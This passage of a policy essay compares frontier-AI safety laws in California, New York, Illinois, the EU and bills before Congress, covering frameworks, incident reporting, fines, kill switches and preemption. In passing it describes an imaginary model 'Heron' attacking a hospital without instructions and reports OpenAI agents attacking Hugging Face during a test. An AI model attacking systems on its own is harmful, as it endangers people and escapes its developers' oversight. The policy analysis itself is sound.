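Take Heron, the imaginary hacking model that goes to 50 partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 12 April. Suppose its developer trained it with 3 × 10^26 operations and had worldwide revenue of $2 billion in 2026. Heron is then three times over the American threshold and thirty times over the European one, and its developer counts as large in all three states. If it also signed the EU code, its main duties fall like this:

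| When | What the developer owes |
|---|---|
| During training | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of knowing that it will |
| Before 1 March | A published framework for California and New York; disclosure statements in New York and Illinois |
| On 1 March | A transparency report for California, New York and probably Illinois, because the partners will be using the model |
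| By the day Heron reaches the EU market | A model report to the AI Office, technical documentation and a summary of the training data |
| Every three months | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments to all three states, unless they agree on another schedule |
| 2028 | A framework and an independent audit for Illinois |

Suppose that on 10 March Heron attacks a hospital without instructions, and a patient dies. The developer learns of it at noon on 12 March. Its reports to New York and Illinois are due by noon on 15 March, its report to the AI Office by 22 March if the EU rules apply to the incident, and its report to California by 27 March. If other patients are still in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within a day.

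The fines depend on the number of violations. If the developer published no transparency report, released Heron without a classifier that its framework requires, and told the public that the classifier was running, California could seek $3 million for the three violations. New York could seek $7 million if a court treated them as one first violation and two later ones.

Illinois wouldn't yet require a framework. It could seek up to $4 million for the missing report and the false statement, or $1 million if the duty to publish the report hadn't begun. Together, the three states could therefore claim at most $14 million for this conduct. The European maximum is 3% of $2 billion, or $60 million.

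The developer earns about $5.5 million a day, so the states' fines would cost it less than three days' revenue and the EU's about eleven days'. If it also filed no disclosure statement for all of 2027, it would owe another $365,000 in New York and the same in Illinois, plus its unpaid share of the regulators' costs. Based on these figures alone, a company might well decide to launch on time and pay, but if it openly treated fines as a business expense, it could expect more lawsuits. New York's attorney general, for example, can use another statute to ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law.

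### Is a law binding if the company writes the standard?

The three state laws list the subjects a developer's framework must cover but let the developer decide what to write about them. A company must define thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, but it chooses where to set them. For example, it could set its biological threshold at a model that designs and builds a new pandemic virus without any human help, and release every model below that threshold. It would probably comply as long as it described this policy honestly and followed it.

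Like the federal ban on deception, these laws can encourage developers to make vague commitments. A developer that promises four weeks of outside testing risks a fine if it stops after three, but a fine is much less likely if it promised only "appropriate testing."

New York's original bar would have let a court decide whether a release created an unreasonable risk, whatever the company's own policy allowed. Negligence cases use a similar test, but officials could have applied this one before anyone was hurt. Developers reasonably objected that nobody knows in advance what a judge would consider unreasonable for a new kind of model. But companies in other dangerous industries operate under such standards, and the amended law removes the duty instead of defining it better.

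The best reply to this criticism is that the laws let a state enforce a company's own commitments. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its framework faced critical press coverage and perhaps a difficult deception case at the FTC. Now California can fine the developer, even if no customer ever read the framework. An analysis of SB 53 by the California Legislature lists this failure to comply among the violations that carry a civil penalty.

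The state laws also make false statements easier to punish. They forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. Unlike the FTC's test for deception, they don't require that a statement be likely to mislead consumers. If a signatory of the White House Accord claimed that an auditor had approved its safeguards against biological weapons when no auditor had looked at them, a state could act even if the company had told only the president. The laws exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a reasonable, honest mistake about a model's abilities isn't a violation.

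Zhu found no published account of xAI's changes to its framework in June 2026. A large developer would now break the law if it made a material change to its legally required framework without publishing a justification within 30 days. Developers can still weaken their frameworks. Anthropic could have dropped its pledge to pause under any of these laws, because it announced the change and gave its reasons.

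Enforcement also depends on someone noticing violations. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, and from 2028 Illinois will have auditors compare what companies do with their written policies. New York will have to rely mostly on the companies' own documents, incident reports from the public, and information that emerges in other states.

The reply is convincing about honesty but much weaker about safety, because a state that can punish a company for breaking its own rules still can't make it adopt better ones. Lawmakers had a reason to leave the standards to companies, since a threshold written into a statute could be out of date within a year. But they could still have set a minimum, such as outside testing for the most dangerous abilities, and let companies decide how to go beyond it.

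## Should federal law make these duties mandatory?

State laws let frontier developers write most of their own safety standards. Congress could instead set a national standard and let officials enforce it before anyone is hurt. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no such law, though members of both parties had proposed several.

### The bills before Congress

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House Accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. The bill would make safety reviews of advanced models mandatory. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner had introduced the bill with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and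 Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. One senator's objection is weak evidence of how the full Senate would have voted.

Warner had proposed another bill in July, the Secure AI Development Act. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* says it would create the first federal mandate for access to frontier models before release. The developer would have to give the NSA the model's weights. That is a much bigger demand than letting testers send the model questions, because anyone who stole the agency's copy would have the whole model. The text from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) covers models whose abilities seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It would therefore cover Wren, the imaginary model that can help make a biological weapon but can't hack,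 while President Trump's voluntary scheme leaves Wren out.

The House has worked mainly on a bipartisan proposal. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI, the government's testing centre. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft also authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget. In exchange, the draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years.

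*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft was split up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations as the state laws and places more duties on larger developers. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed body that can see the company's records at any time.

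According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this body would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Illinois doesn't give its auditors that job. The test could be very permissive. A developer that honestly expected its model to cure several cancers could justify a considerable chance of disaster, and the people harmed might not be the ones cured.

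The act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if he finds in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and he could renew a final order only with a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. If this had been the law in June, Howard Lutnick would have had to give reasons for shutting down Claude Fable 5 to prevent an imminent catastrophe, though he might have avoided this requirement by saying he was concerned about foreign spies.

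Other members of Congress proposed a single strong duty instead of a whole system. The table compares three of their bills with the FRONTIER Act. It draws on LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

| Bill | Main duty | Penalty |
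|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) | Take part in Energy Department tests for dangerous behaviour | At least $1 million a day |
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner, July 2026) | Give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day while the model is available |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, July 2026) | Keep the ability to shut a system down, and obey orders from the Department of Homeland Security to do so | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
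| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan, July 2026) | Follow a published framework, report incidents and accept outside review | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, but their bill would probably not have covered that attack. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible, and its agents were taking part in a test. The FRONTIER Act covers such incidents better. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, and one of those three is losing control of a model.

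Senate leaders meanwhile discussed a broader duty of care. A developer would have had to show the commerce secretary, on request, that it was taking reasonable precautions, and the secretary could have sent government auditors to test its models. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) names the negotiators as John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They were also considering letting the government block an unsafe model, a decision the company could challenge in court. The talks had stalled by the day Cruz stopped Warner's bill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Since Cruz had taken part in them, he may have been objecting to Warner's version of federal rules rather than to federal rules in general.

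### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The result is a weaker mandate for safety rules than it appears, because voters angry about a data centre's electricity use would have given the same answer as voters afraid of rogue agents.

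The new Democratic majorities can't make law alone. Trump has said that officials' existing powers are adequate, and he can veto a bill. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Even a bill Trump was willing to sign would usually need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster.

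Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. Without his support, Republican votes would be harder to win. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill. He also wants Congress to pass the kill-switch bill before the session ends. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

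### What would happen to the state laws

Most of the disagreement in the House has been about preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump tried to get a similar result without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied states with "onerous" AI laws a share of leftover federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules on deceptive practices preempt some state AI laws.

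Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote in response to the order that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that his group says the same of the FTC. Butler is right about the president, because only Congress, or an agency using power Congress gave it, can displace a state's statute.

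Pressure from Washington can work without a court victory. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any judge had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Republican state representative Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill, and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In March, Schatz and five other Democratic senators introduced a bill to cancel Trump's order, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026).

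Supporters of preemption say that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules. The White House warned in March that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, takes a milder position. He wants one consistent standard, but said on 1 December that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

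His association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, according to the same analysis. Very few of those concern frontier models, and the three main frontier laws use the same computing threshold and almost the same definitions. The patchwork of state laws is a real problem for companies selling AI products in many industries, but it is a weak argument against the frontier laws, which were largely copied from one another.

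How much authority a state would lose depends on the federal law's wording. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could enforce much of the federal law instead, so residents of California or Illinois might lose little protection at first, but they would lose more if a new danger appeared and Congress was slow to act. Fiefia said of a three-year freeze on state rules that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He and 202 other state lawmakers had signed a letter against the freeze in the June draft.

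In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, calls the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed. But he thinks that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

Trahan's November revision would make the federal rules a minimum, so that states could keep stricter ones. But it may not be clear which rules are stricter. Suppose federal law requires reports within 72 hours for four kinds of incident, and a state requires them within 24 hours for only two. The state's rule is faster but narrower, and a court might have to decide whether the state could keep it. Companies would also still face different rules in different states, which gives them less reason to support the bill.

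### The argument for binding rules

People who want mandatory duties usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. When a frontier model causes harm, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in its development or release.
2. Competition punishes a developer that is more careful than its rivals.
3. Outsiders can't see what the developer knows about its model.
4. A company can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes expensive.
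5. So outsiders need a law that binds every developer.

Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that outsiders bear the harm. The company had no part in OpenAI's tests but spent two weeks repairing the damage. Developers also suffer when their models hurt people, because they can lose customers and be sued. California, for example, is now suing OpenAI. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity this decade, according to Reuters. If even a small part of that fear is justified, the possible damage far exceeds what any company could pay for.

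Some of the best evidence of competitive pressure comes from the companies' executives. Anthropic cited its rivals when it dropped its pledge to pause. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. They would have less need for a joint slowdown if each company could easily slow down alone. They also can't simply agree to one privately, because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors to hold back their products.

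Trump was unimpressed. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". His question reflects a sensible suspicion, since a company may support a rule because it expects the rule to hurt its rivals more. That is a reason to look closely at what executives ask for, but it doesn't make their account of the competition false. A better objection is that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals carried on, so companies can sometimes resist competitive pressure.

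The July attack also supports the claim about hidden knowledge, because OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks beforehand that nobody at Hugging Face could have known about. Mandatory reporting would help, but a law alone wouldn't make officials competent to examine models. If Congress gave CAISI the power to approve models without the money to examine them, it might approve nearly everything, and the public would trust those approvals more than they deserved. The June draft handled this problem better than most proposals because it combined the extra budget with permission to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

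Several companies have withdrawn promises, and governments withdraw rules as well. Trump ended Biden's reporting duties on his own, and New York removed its bar on dangerous releases before the bar took effect. A federal statute is harder to undo than either of those rules or a company's safety framework, which the company can rewrite quickly. Repealing a statute normally takes both chambers of Congress and the president, and the debate is public.

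These premises make a strong case that promises alone are inadequate, but they don't show that a particular law would do better. A weak federal law that displaced stronger state ones could leave people less safe. A safety group made a similar complaint in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), saying the June draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

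### The argument for staying voluntary

Opponents of mandatory duties have an argument of their own:

1. AI changes faster than Congress can write rules for it.
2. Tests for dangerous abilities are too immature to support legal penalties.
3. Delays help Chinese developers catch up.
4. The costs of compliance protect the largest companies from competition.
5. So the government should rely on voluntary measures, at least for now.

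The FRONTIER Act shows how rules can become outdated. It lets a new Commerce official raise the computing threshold, but its summary mentions no power to lower it. If developers learn to train a model as dangerous as Claude Mythos Preview with half of 10^26 operations, the law will not cover that model. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that AI legislation can't be rushed.

Congress can write rules that go out of date more slowly by letting an agency update the details or by using a broad standard, such as the Senate negotiators' duty of care. Under such a standard, what counts as a reasonable precaution changes with the technology, and judges have applied similar standards to trains, drugs and aircraft. But a company can't be sure in advance what a court will find reasonable.

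On 16 September, Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, used the argument that knowledge is still immature to block the AI Emergency Button Act, a bill by fellow Republican John Kennedy that would require a kill switch in advanced models. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" Paul asked, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay.

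Paul is right that a vaguely worded bill could reach software that endangers nobody, but a computing threshold would exclude most of it. The immature tests are a more troubling problem. Anthropic's quick biology tests, for example, stopped producing clear results either way. A regulator who had to approve or forbid a model on such evidence would often be guessing. This is a serious objection to licensing, but a much weaker one to duties that don't require such a decision, such as reporting a break-in, keeping monitors running during tests, or letting government scientists examine a model before release.

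The argument about China depends on how long testing would delay a release. If open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are about four months behind the best closed ones, Warner's 21-day test would use up about a sixth of that lead, or less if the developer was still finishing its safeguards during the test. A careless release can also help China, since thieves may copy poorly protected weights. The administration has also weakened its own case by approving nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by May, but they could help Chinese developers far more than a three-week test would.

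Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, shares the worry about competition, and Schruers warns that inconsistent rules are hardest on small firms. If following the FRONTIER Act cost every covered developer $5 million a year, an illustrative figure, that would be 1.5% of annual spending for a company that had just reached the act's "large" tier by spending $1 billion over three years. For one that had spent $10 billion over the same period, it would be 0.15%. The smaller company's burden would be ten times as heavy relative to its spending, but 1.5% is unlikely to keep anyone out of the market. The act also reserves its most expensive duty for the top tier. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored it, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for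 advanced AI* (2026).

Developers that publish their weights have a better complaint about unequal burdens, because a law requiring a kill switch for every copy of a model could ban open releases without affecting OpenAI's closed models. Meta, long the best-known American publisher of open weights, refused to sign Europe's code of practice in 2025, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". A law could avoid banning open models by requiring their developers to test more before publication, while they still control the weights. Congress would have to accept that some models might fail those tests and stay closed.

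### If everyone had got Mythos Preview

Whether a mandatory rule justifies the burden it imposes depends a lot on the kind of rule. Suppose a less careful developer had built Claude Mythos Preview and offered it to every customer on 7 April 2026 with ordinary safeguards.

A disclosure law would have changed very little. California's was already in force and would have required the developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release. Hospitals and banks would have learned that the model could break into poorly defended networks, but only on the day criminals could start using it. The law might have had a less visible effect before release, if managers had dreaded publishing such a report and added safeguards first. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which would require some developers to report to the Commerce Department, is the same kind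 of law.

Mandatory testing would have given the government a head start, even without the power to block the release. Under Warner's July bill, the NSA would have had the model's weights by 17 March, three weeks before the launch on 7 April. Its testers could have looked for dangerous flaws in common software and warned the companies that maintain it. Three weeks is long enough for some repairs, since maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, which gives it a reason to keep some flaws secret, so Congress would need a firm rule about reporting them to maintainers. The developer could still have launched on 7 April regardless of the results. It could also have skipped the test and accepted the fine, since the minimum of $100,000 a day is under 2% of the daily revenue of a company that earns $2 billion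 a year.

Licensing could have stopped the release altogether, because the developer would have needed permission first, but it is less certain that an official would have refused. Mythos Preview had beaten only undefended networks in Britain's tests, and GPT-5.5 later matched it without causing any known catastrophe. Depending on how cautious the regulator was, it might have blocked both models or neither. The best outcome would have been permission to release the model to defenders first, which Anthropic chose to do without a licence.

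Licensing also gives officials the most room for favouritism. In August Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about the administration's "unpredictable oversight" and "opaque standards" (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Warner wants mandatory testing, so he objects to officials acting without clear rules, not to oversight itself. A licensing law would address some of his complaint if it included published criteria, deadlines and appeals, but would make the problem worse if it merely told the commerce secretary to approve safe models.

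The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders fall between testing and licensing. If the secretary had acted on 7 April and followed a provisional order with a final one, he could have kept the model offline until 20 August. That is a little longer than open-weight developers would have needed to catch up, if they were four months behind. But he would have had to find that a catastrophe was "present or impending", which is hard to show before an attack. Three weeks of test results would have given him a much better chance of showing it. Warner's bill provides those tests, so it and the FRONTIER Act would be stronger together than either is alone.

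If developers had been liable for damage and required to insure against it, an insurer would have been involved before the launch. Suppose the insurer estimated that an unrestricted release had a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in insured damage, and a staged release a 0.1% chance. The expected losses would be $100 million and $10 million, so the developer could save up to $90 million in premiums by releasing the model to trusted partners first. The government would not have had to forbid an unrestricted release. America already has a similar system for nuclear power, where plant operators have had to carry insurance since 1957 and the law limits their total liability.

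The weakness is in those percentages, because insurers set prices from past losses and frontier models have caused very few. A victim would also have to prove which model an attacker used, which may be impossible if several can do the same job. The June draft would have weakened this approach further by protecting licensed auditors from claims over models they had audited, giving them less reason to audit carefully. None of the four bills in the table includes mandatory insurance among its main duties, though Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for liability rules alongside incident reporting and a power to halt dangerous models.

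### Should proven practice become law?

Many people in this debate would prefer to let companies try safety measures voluntarily, then make the successful ones mandatory. The White House Accord allows for this. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 53, said in a press release that the law "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside auditing.

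This approach has practical advantages. Lawmakers know that a company can follow the rule, because one already does. A careful developer no longer loses out to a rival that skips the same step. The rule can also be precise. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dealing with severe alerts works well for a year, Congress could require something similar of all frontier developers, and it would have records of how often the limit stopped useful work.

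One objection is that the companies would then have drafted their own rules. Regulated industries often help draft theirs, and they know things that legislators don't. The danger is in what they leave out. Companies volunteer for measures they can afford, such as writing reports and hiring auditors. No large developer has tried an indefinite pause, so nobody can call it proven practice. If Congress required only what companies had already tried, it would leave out the duty to pause, which matters most when a model is too dangerous to release.

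The condition "once proven" can also become an excuse for waiting. The companies decide which measures to try and hold most of the evidence on whether they work, so they could keep describing a measure as experimental for years. A deadline in the law would help. For example, the law could require CAISI to report each year on which voluntary practices are ready to become duties, and give it access to the records it needs.

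The FRONTIER Act partly meets the objection. A Commerce official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and outsiders would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate. But frameworks would also have to incorporate "widely-accepted" industry approaches, so companies would keep considerable influence over what counts as adequate.

Even legislators who have passed binding laws turn to voluntary agreements for what those laws don't cover. On 4 September, Sen. Scott Wiener and the lawmakers behind the New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with independent verification (Sen. Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026). None of their three laws can slow a developer down, and a pact could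 be ready long before a federal statute, though each company could leave it when a rival pulled ahead. Companies are well placed to draft rules on how to monitor an agent or when to issue an alert. But they have a direct interest in how much danger should stop a launch, so Congress would have to write that rule itself or assign it to an agency that doesn't depend on them.
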